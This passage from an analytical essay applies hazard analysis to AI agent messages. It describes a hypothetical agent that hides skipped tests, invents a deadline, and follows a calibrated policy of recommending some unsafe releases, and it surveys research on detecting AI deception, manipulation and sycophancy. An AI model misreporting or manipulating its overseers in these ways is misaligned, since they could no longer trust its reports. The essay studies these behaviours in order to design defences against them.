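Some systems engineers have tried to give purpose and urgency a fixed format too. In *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, McDermott and Folds (2024) consider people and machines that hand control to each other when they cannot talk freely. The recipient needs to know the commander's intent (what the commander wants to achieve and why). McDermott and Folds borrow a structure with four parts: a purpose, key tasks, an end state and "expressives", which convey things like urgency.

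In their example, a chief executive asks for help hiring a data manager. The message includes the purpose (to become more competitive), a two-month deadline and the condition that the chief executive will make the final choice. The deadline and the condition are expressives.

This is useful for the release email because it puts urgency and who decides in separate fields. An analyst could then check whether the stated urgency is higher than the facts justify and whether the agent has named the right decision-maker. However, McDermott and Folds present only a proposal and report no test of whether it helps people or machines understand each other better.

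### Data labels and tool calls

An AI agent usually sends an email by calling a tool, which is a function with named inputs. Developers can give each input a type, so that a "deadline" input accepts only a date. This restricts the agent very little if another input accepts any text, as the "content" input of an email tool normally does.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) restricts the information that may go into the text of a message. In its example, a user of a calendar agent adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why.

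The researchers use an adapted form of STPA to get from losses, such as a loss of privacy, to rules that a program can enforce. Every piece of data carries a label that says whether it is private, and anything the agent derives from private data is private too. Rewording the appointment as "a medical visit" therefore does not remove the label. Tools carry labels for what they can do and whether their output is trustworthy. A program outside the agent would intercept each tool call and do one of four things:

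- Block it, for example if private data would reach someone outside the meeting.
- Require a further call, such as an email to every attendee after a change.
- Allow it without asking, which developers might choose for emails that use approved templates.
- Ask the user, if a label says "unsure".

The researchers tested the design only as a formal model in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set size. Alloy quickly found privacy leaks when the rules were absent and none when they were in place. With the rules, the modelled agent could still reschedule a meeting and email the participants. This is good evidence that the rules work together, but it gives little indication of whether labels on real data would be correct. They leave the intercepting program and an evaluation on real tools to future work.

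Privacy labels would not have fixed the release email, because they keep information out of a message, and the agent had left out information the manager needed. The rule that requires a further call could ensure that the manager gets an email, but not that the email mentions the skipped tests. The label for trustworthy output is more helpful, because a program could use it to refuse any deadline that did not come from the contract database.

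### The release email as a form

Suppose the company replaces the release email with a form.

| Field | How it gets its value | This afternoon's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests run | Copied from the test log | 412 |
| Tests failed | Copied from the test log | 0 |
| Tests skipped, by area | Copied from the test log | Payments: 38 |
| Deadline | Entered by the agent | 18:00 today |
| Source of the deadline | Entered by the agent | "Customer contract" |

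If the agent filled in all five fields, each could be right, wrong or blank, which makes 3^5 = 243 kinds of form. A program that rejects blanks reduces this to 2^5 = 32. Also copying the first three fields from the log leaves the agent the two about the deadline, so there are 2^2 = 4 kinds to examine.

The form always shows the skipped tests, so the agent can't omit them. This would be an improvement even if the agent filled in that field itself. To hide skipped tests, it would have to enter a zero, and a program can check a zero against the log much more easily than it can notice a missing sentence.

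The form also excludes the misleading sentence "All 412 tests that ran have passed", and the manager sees the 38 payment tests directly below the 412. The company's designers could still mislead people with a bad layout, such as a large green tick above the numbers, but they can correct it once for all future releases.

The agent can still give a false deadline. It can no longer write "or we lose the contract", but it can enter 18:00 and name the contract as the source. The source field makes a false deadline easier to catch, because the manager knows where to check. A program could more reliably copy the deadline from the contract, if the contract is in a database and the deadline hasn't changed since. If the customer moved the deadline in a phone call, the company may have no record of the new one. And if the deadline really were 18:00 today, the form would still put the manager under time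 pressure, though it would also clearly show that the payment code is untested.

### What the form cannot say

The form has no field for "The payment tests need a server that will be back at 17:00". The manager would want to know this, because they could run the tests then and still release by 18:00. The agent also couldn't use the form to report that a live version is charging customers twice. The company could add fields for both only after someone had thought of them.

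Aviation supplements its limited set of data link messages with voice radio. The FAA tells controllers not to use data link for urgent instructions unless voice is impractical, and to switch to voice when they need to override a data link clearance. The message set can stay small because trained controllers and pilots can say anything else by radio. An agent restricted to fixed forms needs something similar, such as a button that calls in an engineer to look at the tests and talk to the manager. This is safer than letting the agent write freely, but the company then has to pay an engineer to do part of the agent's job.

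The easier solution is a comment field, but it brings back most of the original problem. The agent could enter the 38 skipped tests correctly and add "skipped as usual, safe to ignore". The company could copy the FAA's rule and forbid instructions in comments. Controllers can follow such a rule because they know when they are giving an instruction. For an agent, the company would need a program that judges the content of free text and recognises instructions, including "safe to ignore". A list of permitted reasons ("server down", "test broken", "out of time") avoids this, but only until someone needs to give a reason that isn't on the list.

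People also depart from fixed phrases when shortcuts save time. *Verbal Communication Protocols in Safety-Critical System Operations* (Ladkin, 2012) describes a 1975 train collision near Warngau, Bavaria, that killed 44 people. Two station masters each offered the other a train for the same single track, and each thought the other had accepted. They had apparently taken shortcuts instead of using the required phrases. Software can enforce a message's form more strictly than a rulebook can enforce phrases, so closed sets of messages may work better for agents than for people.

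But restricting messages to permitted forms can't guarantee that the values in them are true. In 2002, two aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany when a controller told one crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, when it was at their ten o'clock. The rules permitted the message, but one value in it was wrong. According to Ladkin, it led the crew to believe that there was a third aircraft, which they couldn't see. They descended and collided with the aircraft they had been trying to avoid.

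A computer with access to radar could have caught that error, just as a computer with the test log can catch a false count of skipped tests. Other fields on the form can't be checked against any record. If the form asked the agent to rate the risk of releasing as low, medium or high, an analyst could list the three possible answers in seconds, but no log would show whether "low" was true. The manager might rely on that rating more than on any of the numbers.

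## The view that messages should be grouped by what the recipient then believes and does

When an email about a new version arrives, the release manager can release the version or hold it. Each of the 10^940 emails the agent could send leads to one of these two decisions. If an analyst treats all emails that lead to the same decision as one message, there are only two messages to examine, and nobody has to restrict what the agent writes.

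Grouping messages by belief is slightly finer than grouping them by action. Suppose the manager releases a version only when they are at least 90% sure it is safe. Each email leaves them with some level of confidence. The danger follows the order of these levels, with a threshold at 90%, although it follows no order among the emails themselves. An analyst who could measure the confidence an email produces could treat the email much like braking force.

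### One message per action

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, proved a result that makes this idea precise. They consider a sender who wants to influence a receiver's decision:

1. Both start with the same beliefs about the state of the world, for example that a version is safe with probability 0.6.
2. The sender chooses a policy, which gives the probability of sending each message in each state. The receiver knows the policy.
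3. The receiver gets a message, works out how likely each state now is using Bayes' rule, and takes the action that is best for them.

The sender may use any number of messages. But whatever the sender can achieve this way, they can also achieve with at most one message per action, where each message recommends an action and the receiver follows the recommendation. The argument is short:

1. Take any policy and sort its messages into piles according to what the manager does after reading each one.
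2. Replace every message in the "release" pile with "I recommend release", and every message in the "hold" pile with "I recommend holding".
3. A manager who reads "I recommend release" knows only that the original message came from the "release" pile. Releasing was the best response to every message in that pile, so it is still the best response when the manager doesn't know which one it was.
4. The manager therefore makes the same decisions in the same circumstances as before.

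Suppose one email would leave the manager 92% sure that the version is safe and another would leave them 98% sure. If the agent replaces both with "I recommend release", the manager's confidence will be between 92% and 98%, which is still enough for release.

With two messages and two states, the analysis fits in a small table.

| Message | The version is safe | The version is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
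| "I recommend release" | No fault | An unsafe version goes live |
| "I recommend holding" | A needless delay | No fault |

This table contains every way an email could lead a rational manager to the wrong decision. Any two analysts who agree on the decisions and the states will produce the same four cells, as Thomas's engineers produced the same eight contexts for the train doors.

### A misleading policy made of ordinary texts

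The theory also shows how an agent can do harm without sending any text that looks wrong. Suppose releasing a safe version is worth 1 to the manager, releasing an unsafe one is worth −9, and holding is worth 0. The manager should release a version only if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.9. Without advice, the manager holds every version, because that probability is only 0.6.

The agent's developers reward it for every release. It recommends release whenever the version is safe, and also for a fraction x of the unsafe versions. When the manager reads "I recommend release", the probability that the version is safe is

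0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4x).

The probability that a recommended version is safe is at least 0.9 as long as x, the share of unsafe versions the agent recommends, is no more than 1/6. The agent can therefore recommend releasing one in six unsafe versions, and a manager who knows this will still follow the advice. Releases rise from 60% of versions to 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/6, or about 66.7%, and one in ten released versions is unsafe.

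The table shows the effect on 300 versions, of which 180 are safe and 120 are unsafe.

| Agent's policy | Versions released | Unsafe versions released | Total value to the manager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives no advice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends release only for safe versions | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Also recommends release for one in six unsafe versions | 200 | 20 | 180 − (20 × 9) = 0 |

The agent's advice is right 90% of the time when it recommends release and always right when it recommends holding, but it is worth nothing to the manager because the harm from the 20 unsafe releases cancels out the benefit of the 180 safe ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigations to run and must report the results honestly. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor can still get convictions in 60% of cases.

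All 200 recommendations can have the same wording, so a reviewer can't tell an email about an unsafe version from one about a safe version by reading them. An analyst using STPA can describe the error as recommending release while the version is unsafe, which fits 20 of the emails but doesn't explain why the agent sent them.

A second agent might report honestly but use tests that miss one in six unsafe versions. Like the first agent, it sends 200 recommendations to release, and 20 of them are wrong. The company should fix this agent's tests, whereas it should train the first agent differently. The company could not tell which agent it has from the texts or the error rate. The agents differ in their policies, including what each would have done if it had known more.

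### Deception in causal games

Ward and three colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception that separates these two agents. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and test two ways to prevent deception. The definition uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what. Deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. In a game, this becomes three conditions:

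- The sender intentionally causes the target's decision. Roughly, if the target were going to make that decision anyway, the sender would be content with a different policy.
- The target has a false belief. They act as if they had observed that something is true, and would have acted differently if they had observed that it is false.
- The sender does not have this belief.

All three conditions concern behaviour, so applying them doesn't require deciding whether the agent has a mind. Sahbane and colleagues illustrate them with a war game that involves no words. A player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and can defend or retreat. The opponent wants to attack only a weak player but can't see which type they face. The player's best policy is always to defend, because the opponent then doesn't attack. A weak player who defends is deceiving the opponent, even though a strong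 player would have made the same move.

The agent that knowingly recommends unsafe versions meets all three conditions. First, if the manager were going to release anyway, the agent would have no reason to avoid an honest policy. Second, the manager acts as if the version is safe and would have held it if they had seen the fault. Third, in these cases the agent would recommend release whether it had observed a safe version or an unsafe one, so it does not count as believing the version is safe. The agent with faulty tests fails the third condition. It would have recommended holding the version if it had observed the fault, so it shares the manager's false belief.

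Sahbane and colleagues also wrote a program that checks a whole policy for deception by going through every possible setting of a game, and rejects deceptive policies during training. They compared it with a method that stops the agent from learning to influence the target. Both methods produced honest agents in the war game. In the other game, the agent could earn a reward only by telling the target which of three numbers to bet on, and could sometimes earn more by naming the wrong one. The agent that couldn't learn to influence the target learned nothing, while the agent with the policy check learned the best honest policy. A test agent with no influence over the release manager would also be useless, since its job is to inform them.

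These are one-round toy games in which the target's behaviour is fixed. Sahbane and colleagues warn that checking every setting might be impossible in realistic problems. Still, their program checks policies, and the fault in the release example is in the policy.

### What the definition leaves out

The definition excludes the agent with faulty tests, even though that agent causes as many unsafe releases as the deceptive one. It is a reasonable definition of deception but too narrow for a hazard analysis. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. A model may repeat a common misconception because its training made that continuation likely, rather than because the falsehood would mislead someone, but the reader is misled either way.

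Some researchers define deception without requiring intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. The receiver's belief must also conflict with the sender's, so this definition would probably exclude the agent with faulty tests too. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

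Ward and colleagues' definition also excludes a false email saying that every test had passed if the manager who received it would have released the version even after observing a fault. STPA would keep the email on the list, since another manager might rely on it. The definition also excludes the case of a manager who knows that 38 payment tests did not run but releases the version anyway for fear of losing the contract, because this manager has no false belief about the tests.

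The definition is therefore more useful for loss scenarios than for listing unsafe control actions. Once an analyst knows that the agent sometimes recommends unsafe versions, the three conditions help the analyst tell whether the cause is the agent's information or its goals.

### When the manager does not know the policy

The limit of one unsafe release in ten depends on the manager knowing how the agent behaves. If the manager wrongly thinks the agent is honest, the agent can recommend release every time. The manager then releases all 300 versions, including the 120 unsafe ones.

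Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that their assumption is strong, and describe settings where it is a reasonable approximation. For example, US prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register clinical trials before they enrol patients. They also prove that a sender can't gain more from other kinds of communication than in their model, so 200 releases is the most any agent could get from a rational manager with accurate expectations. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender who can't commit to a policy can sometimes gain just as much, but again only if the receiver allows for the sender's choice of what to disclose.

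A company could estimate its agent's policy more easily than a judge could estimate a prosecutor's. The company could run the agent on a few thousand old versions whose faults it already knows, and count how often the agent recommends the unsafe ones. The manager could use that rate, provided the agent behaves the same way in real use.

The manager could also announce a stricter rule, to release only at 99% confidence. If they keep to it, the agent can recommend at most one in 66 unsafe versions, which cuts unsafe releases from 20 to about 2. In *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026), the receiver also commits to a rule in advance, and the rule makes competing senders reveal the truth. That model assumes the receiver is fully rational and can compute complex strategies, which may be too much to expect of a busy release manager.

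### Persuasion in the laboratory

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) tested the theory on 384 students. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. In the version closest to Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender committed to a policy that the receiver could see. The sender's best policy was to send "red" whenever the ball was red and half the time when it was blue.

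Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative the senders' policies were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. The theory predicts a correlation of 0.50, but they observed 0.34. In another version, senders could withhold the colour but could not lie about it. The theory still predicts 0.50, because a sender can use silence to get the same result, but the observed correlation was 0.77. This improvement from banning false statements is encouraging for forms that copy their values from a test log.

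The receivers' behaviour matters more for grouping messages. In a simpler experiment with 70 other participants, Fréchette and colleagues compared receivers' behaviour with what the sender's policy implied. The table shows how often receivers guessed red.

| What the message implied | After the message "red" | After the message "blue" | Prediction for a rational receiver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
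| Red was at least as likely as blue | 62% | 38% | 100% |
| Red was less likely than blue | 21% | 5% | 0% |

The word itself made a large difference to decisions, though a rational receiver would care only about what the message implies. Confusion may explain some of this, since it is odd to receive a "blue" message that makes red more likely. Still, if wording affects decisions this much when a message is a single word, an analyst can't safely group two emails together just because they contain the same evidence.

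Most receivers were still consistent. Almost nine in ten kept to a personal threshold in more than 80% of their guesses, guessing red only when its probability reached that threshold. About a quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of a rational receiver's. Others were too trusting or too sceptical. Grouping emails by the confidence they produce might therefore work for a manager whose threshold the analyst knows, but not with a single threshold for everyone.

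Fréchette and colleagues also made receivers harder to persuade, so that they should guess red only if its probability was at least 75%. Senders became more informative, but by one measure the increase was only about a third of what the theory predicts. A strict release manager might likewise get more honest advice, though the improvement may be smaller than the calculation suggests.

Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the ‘Greater Good’*, tested the recommendations on 2,600 people online. Participants in groups of four chose between two options, each with room for two people. They knew what one option would pay them, but only the odds for the other. To maximise the group's total earnings, a computer recommended an option to each person. About 71.5% followed the recommendation. Even when following it was in their own interest, fewer did so than the theory predicts. When it was against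 their own interest, 38% still followed it, largely because they had misunderstood the game.

In the proof, the manager always follows the recommendation because it is always worth following. But in this experiment, many people ignored good recommendations and others followed bad ones. Receivers also departed significantly from the theory in the experiment *Persuasion Bias in Science* when they evaluated evidence, although the participants who played researchers selected that evidence about as predicted. The senders in these experiments were people or simple programs, and people may react differently to advice from an AI agent.

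### More options and more recipients

The number of messages is small only if the recipient has few options. The release manager might also be able to release the version to 5% of customers, run the skipped tests first or ask the agent a question. That makes five messages, which is still manageable. But someone who asks a general assistant about chest pain could do almost anything next. If the recipient responds by writing an email, they have as many possible actions as the agent had possible messages.

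The analyst also has to list every option that matters. An email that leaves the manager 92% sure and one that leaves them 98% sure belong in the same group if the manager can only release or hold. If the manager can also spend ten minutes checking the test log, they might check at 92% but not at 98%. Replacing both emails with "I recommend release" would then remove the hint that a check was worthwhile. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a judge whom the prosecutor has barely persuaded would benefit from even a little more information.

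Having several recipients causes a further problem. Suppose a release needs approval from both the manager and the head of payments, and the agent writes to them separately. The manager's response to an email may depend on what they think the agent told the head of payments, so the same beliefs about the version can lead to different decisions. Kamenica and Gentzkow say that their results do not extend easily to cases where recipients care about each other's actions and receive private messages.

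### Sorting emails requires a model of the reader

The proof begins with messages already sorted by what the recipient does after reading them. It doesn't show how to sort a new email. To sort one, an analyst needs to know what the manager believes beforehand, how sure they need to be, what options they have, what they expect from the agent and how carefully they read.

The table shows how three managers might respond to the release email and to an email that contains only the words "Good afternoon".

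| Manager | After the release email | After "Good afternoon" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is 60% sure that the version is safe and takes the test results at face value | Releases | Holds |
| Is 60% sure and remembers that there are 450 tests | Holds | Holds |
| Is already 95% sure | Releases | Releases |

The release email belongs in different groups for different managers. The last manager was going to release the version anyway, so for them even an email saying "Good afternoon" belongs in the "release" group. The analyst can't tell which group either email belongs in just by reading it.

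Grouping messages this way fits awkwardly with STPA, which considers the manager's beliefs in the later step on causes. An entry such as "the agent sends an email that makes the manager release an unsafe version" gives the outcome where it should give the context, as "a misleading email" did.

Assuming the worst about the manager doesn't help either, because for almost any email the analyst can imagine a manager who would release the version after reading it. Nearly all 10^940 emails then fall into the "release" group, and the grouping no longer distinguishes safe emails from dangerous ones. If the analyst instead assumes a perfectly rational manager who knows the agent's policy, the analysis leaves out the emails that fool ordinary people.

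As a compromise, analysts could describe a few realistic readers, such as a hurried manager, a new one who doesn't know how many tests there are, and one who trusts the agent completely. They could then sort the emails for each reader and compare the results. They would still be predicting how people react, and the laboratory results suggest such predictions could often be wrong.

The grouping is more useful at the start of an analysis, before there are any emails to sort. The analyst lists the recipient's decisions and the states of the world, and marks the combinations that lead to a hazard. For each of these, the analyst uses the guidewords to ask what content could lead to that decision. Using the four cells ensures that the analyst asks how an email could lead to an unsafe release, but it doesn't show that a test summary could omit 38 tests.

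### Pressure changes more than beliefs

Kamenica and Gentzkow distinguish two ways to get someone to do something. Persuasion changes what the person believes. Incentives, which include payments and coercion, change what the person gains or loses. Their model covers only persuasion, so the sender cannot affect the receiver's payoffs.

The false deadline in the release email partly fits this model, because it is a false claim about the consequences of waiting. Suppose the manager believes that holding the version would lose a contract worth 4. Releasing is now the better choice whenever the probability that the version is safe is 0.5 or more, so the initial 0.6 is enough. If the agent makes this claim every time and the manager believes it, the manager releases all 300 versions, including the 120 unsafe ones, without any evidence about safety from the agent. An analyst can include this in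 the model by adding the real deadline to the states of the world. But an analyst who looks only at the decision will group the false deadline with an honest test report, even though the two need different requirements.

A remark such as "I'm surprised you'd want to wait" fits less well. It gives the manager no facts about the version or the contract, but it changes the payoffs by making holding more unpleasant. *Paying and Persuading* (Luo, 2025) extends the theory to a sender who can both inform and pay the receiver. An analyst could treat disapproval as a kind of negative payment, but would have to estimate how much the manager minds it. The laboratory study *Incentives or Persuasion?* suggests that people respond differently to money and information, although in theory the two are parallel ways to influence a choice. Participants demanded more when someone offered them money than when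 someone tried to persuade them.

Rushing the manager fits the theory worst. Being told at 17:55 to decide by 18:00 may not change the manager's payoffs or their beliefs about the version, but only take away the time they need to notice the words "that ran". In the theory, the receiver needs no time to think, so a rushed email and an unhurried one with the same facts would always lead to the same decision.

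## Can content categories be applied consistently to real AI messages?

Guidewords make an analysis systematic only if two readers of the same message tend to find the same fault in it, and if the list includes the faults that agents commit. Since 2025, researchers have labelled thousands of AI replies as misleading, manipulative or sycophantic (too eager to agree with or flatter the user), and several teams have measured how often their judges agreed. Judges do well when a fault is blatant or when someone gives them the facts. They do much worse on borderline messages and on messages whose fault depends on something they can't see.

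### Six dark patterns and three judges

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models for six "dark patterns", ways of steering users against their intentions. Each model received 660 prompts designed to provoke the patterns, and three models judged the replies. Three people also labelled 1,680 examples to check the judges.

On sycophancy, one of the judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave the same answer as the human annotators 89% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds. Sycophancy was rare, so two judges who nearly always answered "no" would agree most of the time without reading anything. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

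kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.27, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement. The judge's agreement was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

The table gives the range of kappa between the human annotators and the three judges, and how often each judge found the pattern in the same set of replies.

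| Pattern | Kappa with humans | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful content | 0.90–0.98 | 56% | 50% | 55% |
| Posing as a person | 0.64–0.75 | 18% | 40% | 35% |
| Fostering friendship to keep the user | 0.62–0.72 | 49% | 73% | 77% |
| Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it | 0.42–0.56 | 49% | 66% | 79% |
| Favouring the developer's own products | 0.44–0.49 | 15% | 19% | 29% |
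| Sycophancy | 0.27–0.73 | 4% | 8% | 13% |

Harmful content is easy to recognise from the text alone. One prompt asked for an essay in which a doctor recommends starvation diets, and a reader can see whether the model wrote it. The changed-meaning category is closest to the misleading sentence in the release email, and the judges disagreed about it a lot. They had both the original and the new version, so they had the facts they needed, but they apparently disagreed about how big a change of meaning counts.

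Kran and colleagues point out that the overall trends across models and patterns stay much the same whichever judge does the labelling. That is good enough for comparing models, but a gap between 49% and 79% is a serious problem for an analyst who needs to know whether a particular email is unsafe.

### When the judge has the answer

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) gave its judges more information. The benchmark tested 17 models, partly on whether they repeat satire as fact or go along with a user's false claim. Three judge models voted on each reply, and they also received either the correct answer or a note explaining what was false or dangerous about the topic.

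For most of the tasks, people then checked about 100 verdicts, half passes and half failures. They agreed with the judges on 95% to 98% of them. Because the samples were balanced, chance agreement was about 50%, so even the lower figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.9. That is close to the result for harmful content in the table above, though these faults can be much harder to spot without help.

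In the main results, when the user sounded confident, 10 of the 17 models were significantly worse at rejecting false claims, by up to 15%. Instructions to be brief made 11 of them worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%, apparently because a short reply leaves too little room to explain why a question's premise is false.

Le Jeune and colleagues also found that when a user's request left out a value that a tool needed, models tended to make one up instead of holding back the call, as they should have. An agent filling in one of the forms discussed earlier might therefore enter a date in a required "deadline" field even if it doesn't know the deadline.

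### Clear and disputed cases of manipulation

Google DeepMind has studied pressure more directly. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, had people discuss public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of changing their minds. For the policy conversations, a model judge looked for eight cues:

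- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or treating them as outsiders
- making the person doubt their surroundings
- making the person doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The release email's deadline is a plain example of the last one.

Gemini used at least one such cue in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal and told not to deceive anyone.

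These percentages depend on the judge, which Akbulut and colleagues tested on two sets of replies. The first set contained clear positive and negative examples, labelled by two to five professors who study manipulation or related subjects, and the judge was right on 94.8% of them. The second contained replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, with the obvious negatives removed. Two people labelled each of these replies, and the judge agreed with them on only 57.3%.

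The experts then labelled a small number of these disputed replies. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and −0.046 between the experts and the ordinary raters. Akbulut and colleagues take this to suggest that the judge's view of manipulation is more stable than a layperson's. That may be true, but 0.15 is still very low. The researchers chose these replies because they were difficult, and chance-corrected scores tend to be low when a sample contains few easy cases, so the figures don't show how much agreement to expect on ordinary email.

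Asking for a score instead of a yes or no doesn't remove the problem. In *CogManip* (2026), people and a model judge rated how manipulative 1,680 dialogues were. The model's scores mostly fell between 20 and 40, while some people used the whole range from 0 to 120. After the researchers rescaled all the scores to the same average and spread, the correlation between human and model scores was 0.459. With so many dialogues, that isn't due to chance, but the two sets of scores share only about 21% of their variation, which is weak support for *CogManip*'s claim of strong evidence that they are consistent. The rescaling also hides a disagreement that matters to safety engineers, because analysts can't set a common threshold for unsafe emails if one analyst's 30 is another's 90.

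In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), judges disagreed on roughly 9% to 14% of AI tutors' replies to students' mistakes. Most of the disputed replies mixed sympathy, hedging, a partial concession and a correction. Much workplace email is written the same way. For example, "You're right that the suite is flaky, though I'd maybe look at payments" warns the manager but also gives them a reason not to act on the warning.

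### Experts who disagree about the word

Some of the disagreement comes from the labels. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 short descriptions of AI behaviour from highly non-sycophantic to highly sycophantic. Although 94.3% of the researchers considered sycophancy a significant problem, they differed widely on what it is. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, meaning that about 18% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the behaviours.

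The average over all 106 experts was very reliable, at 0.96, but this follows almost automatically from the number of people. If one rater has a reliability of 0.184, the average of k raters has

reliability = 0.184k / (1 + 0.184(k − 1)).

For two experts this gives 0.31, and reaching 0.8 takes 18 experts. The figure for two is the relevant one for a company that runs a hazard analysis with two analysts. But the experts rated descriptions, not messages, so the study measures how differently they understand a word. A team that agrees on a written definition beforehand should do better.

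Experts rated deference to a user's opinions as sycophantic whether the model agreed openly (an average of 1.13 on a scale from −3 to 3) or deferred through framing and omission (1.20). When the behaviour concerned the user personally, they rated open flattery as sycophantic (1.15), but their average rating for subtler forms, such as a deferential tone or softened criticism, was close to zero (0.14). Guidewords for slanted facts are therefore more likely to work than guidewords for tone.

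Different definitions also produce contradictory test results. Ye and colleagues note that one benchmark ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested and another ranks it as the least. One measures whether a model gives in when the user disputes a fact, and the other measures validation and framing in personal advice. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 cover models that openly contradict a correct answer to please the user, and only one covers implied deference to the user's abilities.

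### Faults that depend on facts outside the message

A judge who sees only the text of the release email has to guess whether the label "withholding" applies, but checking the email against the test log makes the judgement almost routine.

Sycophancy has a less obvious version of this problem. According to *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), earlier studies were not designed to tell whether a single unseen reply is sycophantic. Many compared a model's answers with and without an opinion from the user, or counted how often it changed its answer under pressure. An agent that tells a manager "I'd release it" could be giving honest advice or saying what the manager wanted to hear. Telling which requires knowing what the agent would have said to a manager who wanted to wait. The paper still tries to detect sycophancy in individual replies, using a deliberately narrow definition.

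A judge may also not know what the writer was obliged to disclose. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) tested this with 75 items about three sets of legal duties: the EU AI Act's transparency rules, the EU's rules on what to tell people when collecting their data, and a US rule for brokers. Three annotators and a model classified each item as meeting the duty, failing it, or falling outside it. The model disagreed with the annotators' most common answer on 18 items. In 12 of those, a person thought the duty didn't apply, while the model marked it as broken. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what the writer had to tell the reader, which also divided people judging omissions in the experiments on deception.

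The researchers then wrote down when each duty applies, and the annotators relabelled 35 of the contested items. Afterwards, a majority of the annotators disagreed with the model on only 9 of the 75. This supports using the manager's responsibilities to decide what an email must contain before anyone judges it, because a rule such as "any release email must list skipped tests" settles in advance whether the duty applies.

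Missing facts are a smaller problem for hazard analysis than these studies might suggest. An STPA entry includes the true context, so the analyst who writes it already knows that 38 tests were skipped. Missing facts become a problem later, when a program or reviewer without access to the log has to enforce the resulting requirement on real emails. Disagreement over when a change of meaning becomes serious, or over what "sycophantic" means, is a worse problem because it also affects the analysts.

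### Smaller questions produce more agreement

Judges also agree more when the categories are coarse. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined what models do when a user disputes their answer. One label had four options for what happened to the model's original claim. On this label, kappa was only 0.54 between two human experts and 0.52 between a model judge and a human, so the difficulty seems to come from the label rather than from using a model as the judge. Even where the two experts agreed, the model judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the four options were reduced to two, whether the model kept its claim or dropped it.

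An analyst with nine guidewords for content could respond to this by using fewer, but the coarser labels would be less informative. In the extreme case, everyone would agree that an email is "wrong", which is all an analyst could record with SHARD's "value" guideword.

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) suggests a way to keep the detail. It notes that reviewing one transcript thoroughly can require extensive research, often feasible only with AI help, and it uses two models as annotators. The models agreed most when they worked in two stages. They first marked each turn for small, observable signals, 50 about the AI and 13 about the user, such as whether the AI acknowledged a correction or the user expressed frustration. They then judged the conversation from the list of signals alone. Giving them the transcript as well generally reduced agreement.

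For the release email, the signals could be "gives the number of tests passed", "gives the number skipped", "states a deadline" and "names a source for the deadline". A fixed rule would then combine them with the test log. This approach closely resembles the requirements produced by a properly written STPA entry. It doesn't guarantee correct answers, since two models can agree on a signal list that omits the important signal. Phrases like "skipped as usual" would also still need their own signal.

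### Two methods applied to the same air traffic task

All of these studies gave the judges a finished message. A safety analyst has the harder job of thinking up the faulty messages, and evidence from air traffic control suggests that two analyses can produce quite different lists of them.

EUROCONTROL's *Individual and Group Approaches to Human Error Identification* (2003) compared HAZOP with TRACEr-lite, a method in which a single analyst goes through a detailed breakdown of a controller's tasks looking for human errors. The agency for European air traffic tried both on three planned systems. One of them, Time Based Separation, would keep arriving aircraft apart by time where controllers had used distance. For the task of putting these aircraft in order, the results were:

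| Found by | Errors and issues | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both methods | 10 | The controller doesn't react to changing weather |
| HAZOP only | 12 | Pilots confuse their call signs |
| TRACEr-lite only | 11 | The controller ignores the sequencing software's advice |

Only 10 of the 33 entries appear on both lists. Eleven of the entries found only by HAZOP, such as pilot errors and equipment failures, were outside TRACEr-lite's scope, so the comparison is a little unfair to TRACEr-lite. Among the 22 entries that both methods could have found, TRACEr-lite missed 1 and HAZOP missed 11.

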